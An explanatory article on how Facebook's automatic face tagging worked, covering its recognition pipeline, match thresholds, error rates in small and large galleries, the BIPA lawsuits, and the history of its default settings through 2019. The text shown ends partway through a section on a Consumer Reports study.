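# Automatic face tagging on social networks and what it shows about face identification

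## How a photo platform puts a name to a face

Automatic face tagging is a feature of photo-sharing services that compares the faces in a newly uploaded picture with faces that already have names, and suggests a name when two faces are similar enough. Facebook introduced the feature as Tag Suggestions in December 2010, and Google added a version to Google+ in 2011. Both companies compared a new face only with the uploader's contacts. Open-world face search uses much the same technique without that limit. A searcher submits a picture of a stranger, and the service tries to identify the person. Facebook's version drew lawsuits under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA), which requires companies to give notice and get written consent before collecting face geometry. The court records describe step by step how the system worked.

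### Manual tagging

Facebook began letting users upload photos in 2005, and for years people did all the naming by hand. Robert Sherman (2012), the company's privacy manager, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Robert Sherman* that a tag was a special link between a photo and a particular user's page. By default, Facebook notified the tagged person, who could then remove the tag, ask for the whole photo to be removed, or block the tagger from tagging them again. In *Patel v. Facebook, Inc*, Judge Sandra Ikuta (2019) added that a tag gave the person access to the photo and let them share it with other friends.

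Users could also tag people who had no account. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found in July 2009 that Facebook notified these people only if the tagger supplied their email address, and that the notice also invited them to join. Non-users who wanted the tag removed had to open an account first.

By December 2010, Facebook users were uploading 100 million photos and adding 100 million tags a day, according to *Facebook knows your face. Big deal!* (Mangalindan, 2010). Each tag on a user's face creates what machine learning researchers call a labelled example, which pairs an input (the picture of a face) with the correct answer (the account it belongs to). Collecting such examples is normally slow and expensive, but Facebook's users produced them for their own reasons. Their tags covered the same people in different light, at different ages and with different expressions,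 which is the variation that makes faces hard for software to recognize. The notices also improved accuracy because they reached the person best placed to spot a wrong label.

Facebook also had many tagged photos per user. Fortune (2018) quoted lawyers for Illinois users, who said that the average user had 53 tagged photos in January 2011 and that Facebook needed 10 to build a stored record of a face. Ikuta noted that Facebook gave a lower minimum of one tagged photo, along with some privacy and regulatory conditions. The average user had more than enough tagged photos by either figure.

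Facebook automated tagging in steps. In a 2010 test described in eWeek's *Facebook Tests New Photo Tagging with Divvyshot Face Detection*, Facebook automatically drew a box around each face, but the user still typed the name. Tag Suggestions later filled in the name too.

### The four stages

Clayton Zellmer never used Facebook, but sued after appearing in photos that friends uploaded. In the appeal, *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Judge Ryan Nelson (2024) divided Facebook's Tag Suggestions into four steps, namely detection, alignment, representation and classification. Ten years earlier, *DeepFace*, by Facebook researchers Taigman, Yang and colleagues (2014), had called these steps the conventional pipeline for face recognition. Facebook later agreed in court that the paper describes its technology, so the paper can supply details the judges left out. It is less useful for the first years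 of Tag Suggestions, when the feature ran on technology licensed from Face.com.

Suppose that a user uploads a photo of a dinner with five people at the table.

In the detection step, the software searches the photo for human faces and crops an image of each one. It does not yet try to tell one person from another.

**Alignment.** The software then centres each cropped face, scales it and turns it to face forward, so that differences between two images come more from the faces and less from the camera angle. DeepFace first finds six landmarks at the eyes, the tip of the nose and the mouth, and shifts, rotates and scales the picture until they sit in fixed positions. It then locates another 67 points, fits them to a generic three-dimensional model of a face, and warps the image so that a face turned aside appears to look straight ahead. Alignment sometimes fails, and the software then drops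 that face.

**Representation.** A neural network converts the aligned image into a list of numbers, which Facebook called a face signature and researchers usually call an embedding. The DeepFace network had nine layers and more than 120 million adjustable parameters. A year later, three Google researchers, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), described a network in *FaceNet* that used only 128 numbers per face. They trained the network so that signatures of the same person would be closer together than signatures of different people. Each image has its own signature, so a second photo of the same person produces a different list of numbers, which should be close to the first.

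**Classification.** Facebook compared each new signature with face templates, the stored strings of numbers that represented known users. According to Nelson, it used only the templates of people who were connected to the uploader and had face recognition switched on. If a signature was close enough to a template, Facebook suggested that person's name, and the uploader accepted or rejected it. Accepting the name created an ordinary tag, which added another labelled photo of that person.

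Accounts of what a template contains vary somewhat. Sherman told the Senate that Facebook worked out what several tagged photos of a person had in common and stored a summary. In *Hard Questions*, a later post for the public, Sherman described a string of numbers generated from the pixels of photos in which the person is already tagged. Judge James Donato was more exact in an April 2018 order, reprinted with Ikuta's opinion. He wrote that a template is a string of numbers that "represents a boundary" between one user's signatures and everybody else's. A new signature that falls inside the boundary counts as a match. Creating a template enrols a person, which means the system can then recognise them, and Facebook did this by default for users who had not opted out.

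| Stage | What it produces | What Facebook kept |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A crop of each face | The uploaded photo; Nelson does not mention storage of the crop |
| Alignment | A centred, front-facing, scaled crop | Nelson mentions no storage |
| Representation | A face signature | Nothing once classification ended |
| Classification | A suggested name, or none | The templates, which existed beforehand, and any tag that the uploader accepted |

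Facebook also estimated for the court how many faces pass each stage, and Donato's order sets out the figures. The software detected about 90% of the faces in photographs and aligned about 85% of those, so roughly 76% of all faces received a signature. In 2014 it matched about 67% of the detected faces with users. Out of 1,000 faces, the software would detect 900, compute signatures for 765 and match about 603 with users. Facebook would have no name for the other 160 or so signatures, about one in five. The calculation is rough, because the rates may not all come from the same year and the match rate rose after 2014.

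### Signatures of people the system does not know

Facebook computed a signature for every face it managed to align, including faces it never named, because the software could identify the uploader's friends only by comparing each signature with the friends' templates. These faces included strangers in the background, people without accounts and, by the same logic, users who had switched face recognition off. In Zellmer's case, neither side disputed that Facebook had made a signature from photos of him that his friends had uploaded.

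Facebook and Zellmer at first disagreed about how long these signatures lasted. Donato (2022), in *Zellmer v. Facebook, Inc*, recorded that Facebook told the trial court it deleted any signature that matched no template, and that Zellmer replied that this was not always so. Two years later, Nelson wrote that signatures existed for "a tiny fraction of a second" and that Facebook deleted them whether or not they produced a match. As a result, nobody could check afterwards whose faces the software had processed. Donato had already noted in 2018 that Facebook could not reliably determine whether it had ever computed a signature from a given photograph.

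Facebook argued that non-users stayed anonymous throughout. Its lawyers said in a filing quoted in MediaPost's *Non-Facebook Users Can Proceed With Suit Over Facial Recognition, Judge Rules* that it did not create, save or store templates for them, and a Facebook engineer stated that a signature can't be used to name an unknown face without a template to compare it with. Nelson accepted this and held that signatures were not biometric identifiers under BIPA. Facebook's account describes the technology fairly, but the anonymity comes only from the missing template, because the same network produces the same kind of signature for users and non-users. If Zellmer had joined Facebook, left the feature on and been tagged in some photos, an identical signature from an identical photo could have produced a name.

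Accounts of what the numbers measure also conflict. In 2012, Facebook explained on its help page that it calculated templates from facial features, "like the distance between the eyes, nose and ears" (quoted in Sherman, 2012, *Questions for the Record from U.S. Senator Al Franken*). Nelson, relying on a declaration by a Facebook product manager, wrote that a signature reveals neither facial features nor the distances between them. The accounts may conflict partly because the help page is older than DeepFace and may describe an earlier program.

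Whether the software uses individual facial features depends on the stage. DeepFace's alignment stage locates the eyes, nose and mouth. The network that follows works on the pixels of the whole aligned image, and no engineer instructs it to measure distances. Expert witnesses disagreed on this in the Northern District of California's *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (2018). Atif Hashmi, for the users, said that the software extracts features such as eyes, nose and chin step by step and turns them into numbers. Matthew Turk, for Facebook, said that it weighs pixel values across the entire image and would calculate a signature even for a picture without a face.

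### Verification, identification and the threshold

Face recognition software can perform two different tasks, verification and identification. In verification, someone claims an identity and the software checks whether the face matches it, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. In identification, no identity is claimed, so the software compares the face with a set of known faces, called the gallery, to find out whose it is. *A Survey of Face Recognition* (2022) defines the result as either one of the identities in the gallery or "not recognized". Tag suggestion is a form of identification in which the uploader's connections are the gallery.

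Both tasks involve scoring how alike two strings of numbers are and checking whether the score passes a threshold. Three very short strings can show the arithmetic. For simplicity, each template here is a single typical signature, whereas Facebook's templates described a boundary.

- New face: (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- Ana's template: (0.8, 0.6, 0)
- Ben's template: (0, 0.6, 0.8)

The squares of the numbers in each string add up to 1, which puts all three on the same scale. The basic similarity measure in DeepFace is the inner product, which multiplies the two strings position by position and adds the results, giving two identical strings a score of 1.

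- New face and Ana: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96
- New face and Ben: 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.48

Suppose the threshold is 0.9. To verify that the new face is Ana's, the software makes one comparison, gets 0.96 and accepts the match. To identify the face, it makes both comparisons, takes the higher score, checks it against the threshold and suggests Ana. With a threshold of 0.97, it would suggest nobody, which would be a missed match if the face really is Ana's.

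Some systems measure distance instead, where a lower number means a closer likeness. Schroff and colleagues used the squared distance between signatures, which ranges from 0 for identical faces to 4, and a cut-off of 1.1 correctly sorted all the pairs of faces in their illustration. The new face is 0.08 from Ana and 1.04 from Ben on that measure, so a cut-off of 1.1 would accept both. A cut-off that suits one network's signatures can be useless for another's, so engineers have to set it by measurement.

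They do so by measuring, at each candidate threshold, the share of same-person pairs that the system accepts and the share of different-person pairs that it wrongly accepts. The second share is the false match rate, which Schroff and colleagues call the false accept rate. If *P* is the set of all pairs of images showing different people, and *F(d)* is the set of those pairs whose distance is *d* or less, the false match rate at threshold *d* is |*F(d)*| / |*P*|. Loosening the threshold never lowers either share, so accepting more correct matches may also mean accepting more false ones.

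Counting of this kind normally requires pairs already labeled as same-person or different-person. *How Far is Too Far?* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't need labels. It plots all the distances that a network produces, which are expected to form one hump for same-person pairs and another for different-person pairs, and puts the threshold at the lowest point between them. The method reached an average accuracy of 94%. A platform with many hand-made tags needs it less, because the tags serve as labels.

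Identification is harder when the face's owner is not in the gallery. If Ana had no account, her template would be missing and the best remaining score would be Ben's, at 0.48. The software would correctly report no match at a threshold of 0.9, but at 0.4 it would suggest Ben. Ben is the only wrong name it could suggest here, and each template added to the gallery would add another.

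## Why matching among friends differs from searching for a stranger

The size of the gallery affects how often face recognition software names the wrong person, and its membership determines whom a searcher can identify.

### Open-set identification with a small gallery

Identification is closed-set if the person in the picture is certain to be in the gallery. The software then only has to pick the best match. In open-set identification, the person may not be in the gallery, so the software also has to decide whether to suggest a name.

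Tagging is open-set identification with a very small gallery, though it can look closed-set because people mostly photograph people they know. In *Autotagging Facebook*, Stone, Zickler and Darrell (2008) collected photos from 53 volunteers and found that well over 99% of the people tagged in the volunteers' albums were friends of the photographer. But this figure excludes untagged faces. The researchers estimated that about 30% of Facebook photos with people in them had no tags, and noted that some people in photos were not members. In Facebook's 2014 figures, about one signature in five matched nobody, which also suggests an open-set problem, although some of those faces probably belonged to friends whom the software failed to recognise.

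In a follow-up study, *Toward Large-Scale Face Recognition Using Social Network Context*, Stone, Zickler and Darrell (2010) reported that Facebook users had an average of 130 friends, when the site had more than 400 million users. Their college-age volunteers averaged 645 friends. Even a gallery of 645 people leaves out more than 99.999% of the site's users.

### How false matches grow with the gallery

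Let *N* be the number of templates in the gallery and *f* the false match rate. If every comparison with a wrong person has the same probability *f* of producing a false match, a search produces *N* × *f* false matches on average.

If a single comparison gives a false match with probability *f*, then *N* independent comparisons all avoid one with probability (1 − *f*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. Grother (2026) calls this chance the false positive identification rate in *Face Recognition*, a talk on the tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This rate is almost equal to *N* × *f* when that product is far below 1.

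Suppose that *f* is one in a million, the default in NIST's one-to-one tests according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. Suppose also that the person in the photo has an 80% chance of being in the gallery and, if they are, the software has a 95% chance of recognising them. A photo of one person then yields 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 true matches on average, whatever the size of the gallery, but the number of false matches depends heavily on that size.

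| Templates in the gallery | True matches per photo | False matches per photo | Chance of at least one false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (a list of friends) | 0.76 | 0.0003 | 0.03% |
| 1 million | 0.76 | 1 | 63% |
| 12 million | 0.76 | 12 | Over 99.99% |
| 1 billion | 0.76 | 1,000 | Practically 100% |

Among friends, about one suggested name in 2,500 would be wrong, whereas in the gallery of a billion only about one match in 1,300 would be right. Sorting those matches by score would usually move the right one towards the top, though.

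Even a low error rate per search can produce many errors over many searches. Grother describes a casino that compares its visitors with a book of 500 known cheats. At a false match rate of one in a million, one search in 2,000 produces a false match, so 10,000 visitors a day produce five. Facebook's users were uploading 100 million photos a day by late 2010. If each photo had shown one face, the 300-friend case would have produced about 30,000 wrong suggestions a day, each shown to an uploader who could probably see that it was wrong.

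Using the same 80% for both galleries keeps the arithmetic simple, but the galleries are not equally likely to contain the person photographed. If a user photographs a stranger on a train, the stranger is almost certainly not among the user's 300 friends, so friends-only matching finds no true match and hardly ever a false one. A gallery of a billion faces may well include the stranger.

### Relatives, lookalikes and uneven error rates

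The formula for the chance of at least one false match holds only if the comparisons are independent, so that one false match does not make another more likely. Real photos can break this condition. Grother shows a face image of 32 by 24 pixels that scored high against the wrong person. Such a poor image could falsely match several templates at once, and faces in the background of a group photo may be nearly as small.

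The average number of false matches, *N* × *f*, holds even if the comparisons are not independent, but *f* has to be the average rate for the people actually in the gallery, and relatives raise that rate. If one of an uploader's 300 friends is the sister of the woman in the photo, and the software confuses the two once in 100 comparisons, the expected number of false matches rises from 0.0003 to about 0.0103, nearly all of it due to the sister. This is likely to be common on a social network, because family members often share friends. In a gallery of a billion, the sister would add the same 0.01 to an expected 1,000 false matches, but she could still appear near the top of the results and look convincing.

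Twins are even harder to tell apart. Grother gives twins, siblings and mislabelled records as reasons why some wrong people score as high as the right ones in a gallery of 12 million mugshots. Twins, triplets and other multiples made up about 3.2% of US live births in 2022. A threshold strict enough to exclude an identical twin would also exclude many photos of the right person.

False match rates also vary with sex, age and region of birth. Grother reports results for a 2023 algorithm from the biometrics company Innovatrics, using a single threshold with a nominal false match rate of about one in 33,000. The algorithm confused Polish men aged 20 to 35 with one another about once in 16,000 comparisons, but Kenyan women aged 20 or under about once in 200. At that threshold, comparing a photo of a young Kenyan woman with 300 friends from the same group would produce 1.5 false matches on average.

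When false match rates differ between groups, engineers can calculate the expected number of false matches for each group in the gallery and add the results. Grother gives the example of a gallery with 20,000 people from one group, who falsely match each other once in 100,000 comparisons, and 80,000 from another, who do so once in 10 million. Grother assumes there are no false matches between the two groups.

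- Smaller group: 20,000 × 0.00001 = 0.2 false matches per search
- Larger group: 80,000 × 0.0000001 = 0.008 false matches per search

A thousand searches from each group would produce 200 false matches for the smaller group and 8 for the larger. The smaller group has 25 times as many errors because the software rates its members as more similar to one another.

A person's friends are often close to them in age and background, so the expected number of false matches is probably higher than 0.0003 for many real lists of friends. But it would have to be more than three million times higher to reach the 1,000 expected in the gallery of a billion.

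### How search services handle false matches

The usual way to limit false matches in a large gallery is to raise the threshold. To bring the expected number of false matches in a gallery of a billion down to 0.0003, the false match rate would have to fall to 3 in 10 trillion. The same software would then miss more of the people who are in the gallery. Grother adds that some algorithms keep their false positive identification rate roughly constant as the gallery grows. Their false match rate per comparison must therefore fall as templates are added.

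A service can also leave the decision to a human reviewer. In what Grother calls investigation, the software applies no threshold and returns a fixed number of candidates, ranked by score. A list of eight, for example, can include a true match whose score is too weak to pass a threshold. But the software returns eight faces even when the right person is not in the gallery, so every such search produces a false alarm, and the reviewer has to reject all eight candidates to avoid an error.

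Clearview AI, which sells face search to police, combines thresholds with human review. In Grother's illustration, a search with the threshold at 45 returns nothing. If the investigator lowers it to 42, the search returns two leads, and the investigator then has to compare each face by eye and look into the context of the case.

Human review works less well for strangers than for friends. Grother considers software far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, but says people may do better in a few cases, including when they know the face well. An uploader checking a tag suggestion usually knows both the person in the photo and the friend the software named, while an investigator looking at a list of candidates may know none of them. Mistakes at this stage can lead to wrongful arrests, and Grother cites those of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey.

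### Error rates in NIST's tests

NIST runs developers' algorithms on images the developers cannot see. For one-to-many search, it fixes the false positive identification rate at 0.003, or 3 in 1,000 searches, and compares how often each algorithm misses a person who is in the gallery. Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N* described this setting in February 2024.

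The best miss rates are very low. In April 2025, the Japanese company NEC led NIST's category for mugshots in a gallery of 12 million, missing 7 in 10,000 searches (0.07%), according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. In August 2026, the French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top performance in a newer round of the test.

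These results imply a much lower false match rate than the one in a million used above. If NIST kept the 0.003 setting in 2025, NEC's algorithm produced about 0.003 false matches per 12 million comparisons, or 2.5 in 10 billion. At that rate, a search of a billion faces would produce 0.25 false matches on average instead of 1,000. This extrapolates from a gallery 80 times smaller, but it suggests that gallery size is much less of an obstacle than it was when Facebook introduced Tag Suggestions, at least for good photos.

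Mugshots are easier to match than most pictures on a social network because police take them under controlled conditions, with the person facing the camera. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) used mostly images of this general kind, with 26.6 million reasonably well-controlled portraits of 12.3 million people and only 2.5 million images by photojournalists and amateur photographers. NIST warned that for at least 5% of images, the right person often came first but with a score too weak to tell a true match from a false one, so a human had to decide.

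Algorithms have since become better at handling difficult photos. For the 2026 talk, Grother added his own 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people and used ten algorithms to search for it with other photos of him. The portrait came first, with a high score, for photos that included one in shadow and one in full profile. A few other photos gave weak matches or none in the first 50 results. This test of one person's face gives no general error rate, but it shows that an old portrait can be enough to identify someone in a casual photo.

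Long gaps between photos still cause errors in identifying young people. Grother reports results for Clearview AI's 2024 algorithm on a gallery of 1.6 million photos taken at border crossings. When the gallery photo dated from a person's early teens and the search photo was ten years newer, the algorithm missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males. Tagging platforms can reduce this problem because their users keep uploading and tagging recent photos.

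### Using social connections to improve tagging

Social connections can also help software choose between the names that remain in a small gallery. Stone and colleagues tested this in 2008 by combining face recognition with information from Facebook about who knew whom. They limited the possible names to the photographer and the photographer's friends, and gave each possible set of names for the faces in a photo a total score:

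*E* = Σ (score for each face and its name) + Σ (score for each pair of names)

The score for a single face combined its resemblance to the named person with the number of times the photographer had already tagged that person. The score for a pair of faces depended on whether the two people named were friends and whether they had appeared together in earlier photos. The researchers used training photos to set the weight of each kind of information. The model calculated the probability of each set of names as *e*^*E* divided by the sum of *e*^*E* over all possible sets, and used these probabilities to choose the most likely name for each face.

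Suppose the software recognises Ana in a photo, but the man beside her could be either Ben or Carl. If Ana has often appeared in photos with Ben and never with Carl, the pair Ana and Ben scores higher than the pair Ana and Carl.

The researchers drew on 438,489 labelled face images and tested the model on 722 faces. Face recognition alone put the right name first for 39% of them and in the top 20 for 64%. With all the social information added, these figures rose to 51% and 79%, though the system still put a wrong name first for almost half the faces.

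The test was also easier than real tagging in some ways. The researchers used only photos with exactly two usable, labelled faces, and they knew that nearly every labelled person was a friend of the photographer. This made the test close to closed-set, so it did not measure how often the system would give a friend's name to an outsider. Most of the volunteers attended the same college and many knew one another, which may have made their social information unusually useful. However, privacy settings hid some connections, and the researchers expected better results with full access to Facebook's data.

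Their 2010 study used an improved face recognition program and an even narrower list of names, limited to people already tagged in the photographer's photos or alongside the photographer elsewhere. Combining face recognition with social information again worked better than using either alone. On average, the volunteers had appeared in tagged photos with only 13% of their Facebook friends, so past photos predicted who would appear next better than the full list of friends did.

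Stone and colleagues argued from these results that social information might be the key to recognising faces among the hundreds of millions of people on the web. Their method depends on knowing who took the photo, which keeps the list of likely names short. A search service given a single picture of a stranger has no such shortlist, so the results are better evidence for tagging on a large network than for open-world search.

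### The two designs compared

The designs differ in their error rates, in who has access to names, and in what the people whose faces they use have agreed to.

| | Friends-only matching | Open-world search |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in the gallery | The uploader's connections who have templates and face recognition switched on | Anyone whose picture the service has collected, including people without accounts |
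| Who may ask | A user who uploads a photo | Anyone whom the service accepts as a user or customer |
| Who agreed | Both people accepted the connection, but Facebook enrolled users by default | The searcher; the people in the gallery may not know about it |
| What the asker learns | Usually a name they already know | The identity of a stranger, or a lead to it |

Facebook restricted both who could search for a person and which faces a search could match. A user could upload a picture of anybody, but could get a suggestion only for a connection. Access rules at open-world services can limit the number of searchers, but not the number of people each searcher can find. PimEyes offers searches to the public, while Clearview AI sells mainly to police.

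Friends-only matching also lacked full consent. Accepting someone as a friend did not mean agreeing to face recognition, and users who never opened the settings stayed enrolled. People without accounts had no setting to change. The design at least let users leave the gallery and limited the gallery's use to people they had connected with.

The largest difference is probably how much the person asking learns. An uploader can normally name the people in a photo of their own dinner, so a tag suggestion mainly saves typing. But a user with 645 connections may not recognise all of them, and the software might find an acquaintance in the background whom the uploader missed. Accepting the suggestion can also tell other people who see the photo a name they didn't know. In open-world search, the purpose is usually to find an unknown name. The searcher may then be able to find the person's job, address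 or social media accounts, none of which was visible in the picture.

### Whether the difference is only one of configuration

Matching among friends and searching for a stranger are arguably two configurations of the same system. Nelson's account of Tag Suggestions gives this view some support, because Facebook checked each signature against only some of the templates it held. Donato described the templates as separating one user from everybody else, so they could also work outside that user's circle of friends. On these accounts, Facebook could have searched more widely by changing which templates the software looked up.

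A useful wider search would also have needed other changes, such as a stricter match threshold, because a threshold that suits a few hundred friends can produce far too many wrong names among hundreds of millions of users. In 2008, Stone and colleagues expected their face recognition program's performance to "plummet" without the restriction to friends, even on their small dataset. NIST's recent results suggest that this technical barrier is now much lower and so protects people less than it once did.

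Even a search of every template in Facebook's gallery could not have named non-users such as Zellmer, because it held no templates for them. To identify them, Facebook would have had to obtain pictures already linked to their names and build templates from those pictures. This would have required collecting and storing new data about people, not just changing settings.

The configuration argument is strongest for people who already have templates, because a company could open those templates to strangers' searches without taking another photo or computing another template. But these people would face a different risk, because strangers could use templates that only worked for their friends before. Facebook's restriction to friends was a company policy carried out in software, and it would protect users only as long as the company kept it.

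## Facebook's Tag Suggestions, 2010 to 2019

Between 2010 and 2019, Facebook suggested tags only among friends, but it added new uses for face templates and replaced the settings that controlled them. For most of that time, face recognition was on for adults unless they turned it off.

### The US launch in December 2010

Justin Mitchell, a Facebook engineer, announced Tag Suggestions in a blog post on 15 December 2010. Mangalindan wrote that a small group was already testing the feature, and the Associated Press (2010) reported that users in the United States would get it in the coming weeks. Facebook had more than 550 million users worldwide at the time.

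Two months earlier, Facebook had let users apply one name to several pictures of the same person, according to eWeek's *Facebook Photos Use Facial Recognition for Easier Tagging*. Tag Suggestions also proposed the name. In Mitchell's example of a cousin's wedding, the software would group the pictures of the bride and suggest her name. The uploader could then tag them all by clicking "Save" once.

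Facebook presented the feature as a convenience. The company wrote in a post that many users had said "tagging photos can be a chore", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook facial recognition software suggests photo tags* (2010). Some commenters called the idea creepy. Users who didn't want their names suggested had to open their privacy settings, click "Customize Settings" and disable "Suggest photos of me to friends".

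### How friends' tags enrolled a user

Facebook could enrol a user from a single tagged photo if the user had not opted out and met its other conditions. Sherman said at a 2012 hearing, transcribed in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 112-851*, that the feature was off by default for teenagers under 17.

Users did not have to upload photos themselves for Facebook to create their templates. Suppose a woman joins Facebook and posts no pictures of herself. A friend tags her in a wedding photo, and Facebook notifies her. If she does nothing, Facebook can create her template from that photo. When another friend uploads pictures of the same wedding, the software can suggest her name.

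A user could take a photo out of her template by removing the tag, but only after someone had added the tag. AFP's *Facebook under fire for photo tagging feature* (2011) reported that Graham Cluley of the security company Sophos complained in June 2011 that Facebook didn't give users the right to approve tags in advance. By July 2012, Facebook had added a review step, which Sherman said let users approve tagged posts before the posts appeared on their own pages.

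Sherman also told the Senate that Tag Suggestions used only data that people had "voluntarily provided to Facebook". This was true of Facebook's users as a group, who had uploaded the photos and added the tags, but not necessarily of the person enrolled, whose friends could have supplied both the picture and the name.

Facebook's 2012 help page, which Sherman quoted in written answers to Senator Al Franken, listed tagged photos as the only source of a template. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) also listed the user's profile picture. Facebook may have begun using profile pictures after 2012, or the help page may have been incomplete.

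### The wider rollout of 2011

Facebook extended the feature to other countries in the first half of 2011. On 7 June, Cluley wrote that many users had found it switched on without notice. Mitchell confirmed the same day that Facebook had been rolling it out for several months and that it was now "available in most countries" (Boulton, 2011, *Facebook Facial Recognition Goes Where Google Doesn’t Dare*).

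A Facebook spokesperson then conceded that the company "should have been more clear with people during the roll-out process". The Register (2011) noted that Facebook said this only after the site, and presumably other publications, had asked why it had not informed its users. Facebook apologised for how it had communicated but left the feature on by default.

Most of the critics objected to the feature being on by default. Cluley argued that users should have to opt in. Edward Markey, a member of the US House of Representatives, said that letting people disable the feature after Facebook had included them was "no substitute for an opt-in process". He added that if the feature was as useful as Facebook claimed, it should succeed without automatic sign-up. European data protection officials also objected, and Facebook withdrew the feature from Europe the following year.

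On 10 June 2011, the US advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and three other organisations complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. They asked the FTC to stop Facebook from collecting and using biometric data without users' opt-in consent, according to EPIC's *In re Facebook and the Facial Identification of Users*. They argued that Facebook had turned photos uploaded for sharing into an identification system under its sole control.

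### What switching the feature off did

At first, switching off suggestions seems to have left the template in place. EPIC complained in 2011 that users who wanted their data deleted had to contact Facebook separately through a hard-to-find link. Facebook did not tell them whether it would start collecting the data again when a friend next tagged them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published instructions that year for deleting what it called a user's "facial fingerprint".

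By July 2012, when Sherman quoted the help page to the Senate, Facebook was also promising to delete the template of anyone who turned off tag suggestions. The Justice Department likewise said in 2019 that Facebook either deleted an existing template or did not create one.

Friends could still tag the user by hand, and the software still computed a brief signature for the user's face in each new photo. The user could turn the feature back on later.

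Consumer Reports, a US nonprofit that tests products, disputed part of this account. McInnis (2019) told the FTC in *Request to Investigate Facebook, Inc.’s Misrepresentations of its Face Recognition Setting* that the Tag Suggestions setting only stopped friends from seeing the suggestions, while Facebook kept creating and storing templates. Facebook later told the organisation that the setting did opt users out of face recognition. The Justice Department's version is probably more reliable, because the department was suing Facebook and, according to World Privacy Forum's *Highlights of the FTC and DOJ Facebook complaint and order*, the government had obtained millions of pages of material from the company.

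But users in 2019 had little chance of knowing this. Consumer Reports' *Facebook Updates Facial Recognition Settings After CR Investigation* found nothing on the site to suggest that turning off Tag Suggestions stopped Facebook from collecting and using face recognition data.

### Suspension and return, 2012 and 2013

Facebook took Tag Suggestions down in the first half of 2012. Sherman told the Senate in July that the company wanted to make the feature more efficient, because users were uploading as many as 300 million photos a day. Facebook had just bought Face.com, whose engineers were working on the improvements.

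The feature returned to the United States in 2013. The Next Web reported that it was still on by default and that Facebook described it as the same feature as before. The setting now read "Who sees tag suggestions when photos that look like you are uploaded?", and users could choose "Friends" or "No One". Some users could not opt out in advance because they could not change the setting until Facebook brought the feature to their accounts.

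Facebook announced the return in a post on its privacy page. The Next Web doubted that most US users had seen the post, because it had few likes, shares and comments. Facebook restored the old default without asking users whether they wanted face recognition, though the relaunch would have been an obvious time to ask, especially after the complaints of 2011.

In a later complaint to the FTC, EPIC said Facebook had 1.19 billion monthly users in 2013. That is an upper limit on how many people the default could have affected, because it includes Europeans, who no longer had the feature.

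| Date | Facebook users | Photos and tags | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2010 | More than 550 million | 100 million photos and 100 million tags a day | Mangalindan |
| June 2011 | More than 600 million | More than 3 billion photos a month and 100 million tags a day | AFP; EPIC |
| July 2012 | About 900 million | Up to 300 million photos a day | U.S. Senate; Sherman |
| 2013 | 1.19 billion a month | – | EPIC |
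| 2018 | More than 2.2 billion a month | – | U.S. Department of Justice |

Facebook would not tell Franken how many of its users had face templates. In the written answers of 2012, Sherman called the number "sensitive and proprietary information".

### The new features of December 2017

On 19 December 2017, Facebook announced three new uses for its templates. *Managing Your Identity on Facebook With Face Recognition Technology* (Quiñonero Candela, 2017) described these uses as tools to help people manage their identity.

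- **Photo Review** notified users when they appeared in a photo, even if nobody had tagged them.
- **Profile photo alerts** told users when someone else uploaded a picture of them as a profile photo.
- **Automatic alt text**, which describes pictures to people who use screen readers, could now include the names of people in a photo, even if nobody had tagged them.

Photo Review and the profile photo alerts notified the person in the picture instead of the uploader. MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s AI Will Tell You When Any Picture of Your Face Gets Uploaded* called the notices about untagged photos "a decent privacy idea" because they could help people keep track of pictures of themselves.

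Photo Review had a large gap, though, because Facebook notified people only if the uploader had shared the photo with an audience that included them. If someone posted an embarrassing picture of a colleague and left the colleague out of the audience, Facebook would not notify the colleague. This followed the uploader's privacy choice, but it excluded some of the photos people would most want to know about.

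The profile photo alerts probably also needed a larger gallery than Tag Suggestions. An impersonator is often not a friend of the person whose picture they use, so comparing the picture only with the templates of the impersonator's friends would miss many cases. Facebook could search more widely without telling the uploader whose face it had found, because the alert went to the person recognised. The larger gallery would also have made Facebook more likely to alert someone to a picture of a stranger by mistake.

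All three features ran on the same templates as tag suggestions, and Facebook put all four behind one switch, called Face Recognition. Sherman wrote that participants in the company's research had preferred a single control to a long list of products, but acknowledged that some might criticise the "all or nothing" approach. With a single switch, a user who wanted impersonation warnings also had to accept tag suggestions.

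Facebook set Face Recognition according to each user's old Tag Suggestions setting. It was initially off for users who had chosen "No One" and on for those whose setting was "Friends", the default. Gizmodo's *Facebook’s New Face Recognition Features* reported that Facebook confirmed it had originally enrolled everyone until they opted out. Longstanding users who had never changed their settings therefore got the new features.

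Between January and April 2018, according to the Justice Department, Facebook placed a notice about the change at the top of these users' News Feeds. The notice described the new uses, stated whether face recognition was on or off, and linked to more information and to the settings page. If a user clicked neither link, Facebook showed the notice three times and then moved the user to the new setting.

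EPIC objected in its later complaint that Facebook had turned the technology on in 2013 without express consent and was now enrolling the same people in new uses. A Facebook spokesperson, quoted by McInnis, told Wired that the new setting was "not on by default" because it respected "people's existing choices". Those choices included Facebook's own default for anyone who had never opened the settings.

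### Users without the new setting

Some US users never received the new setting. Consumer Reports noticed this in June 2018 and investigated in May 2019. It recruited 34 Facebook users through a service that pays people to test websites, and recorded their screens while they looked for the setting. It excluded two who lived outside the United States and one who did not finish.

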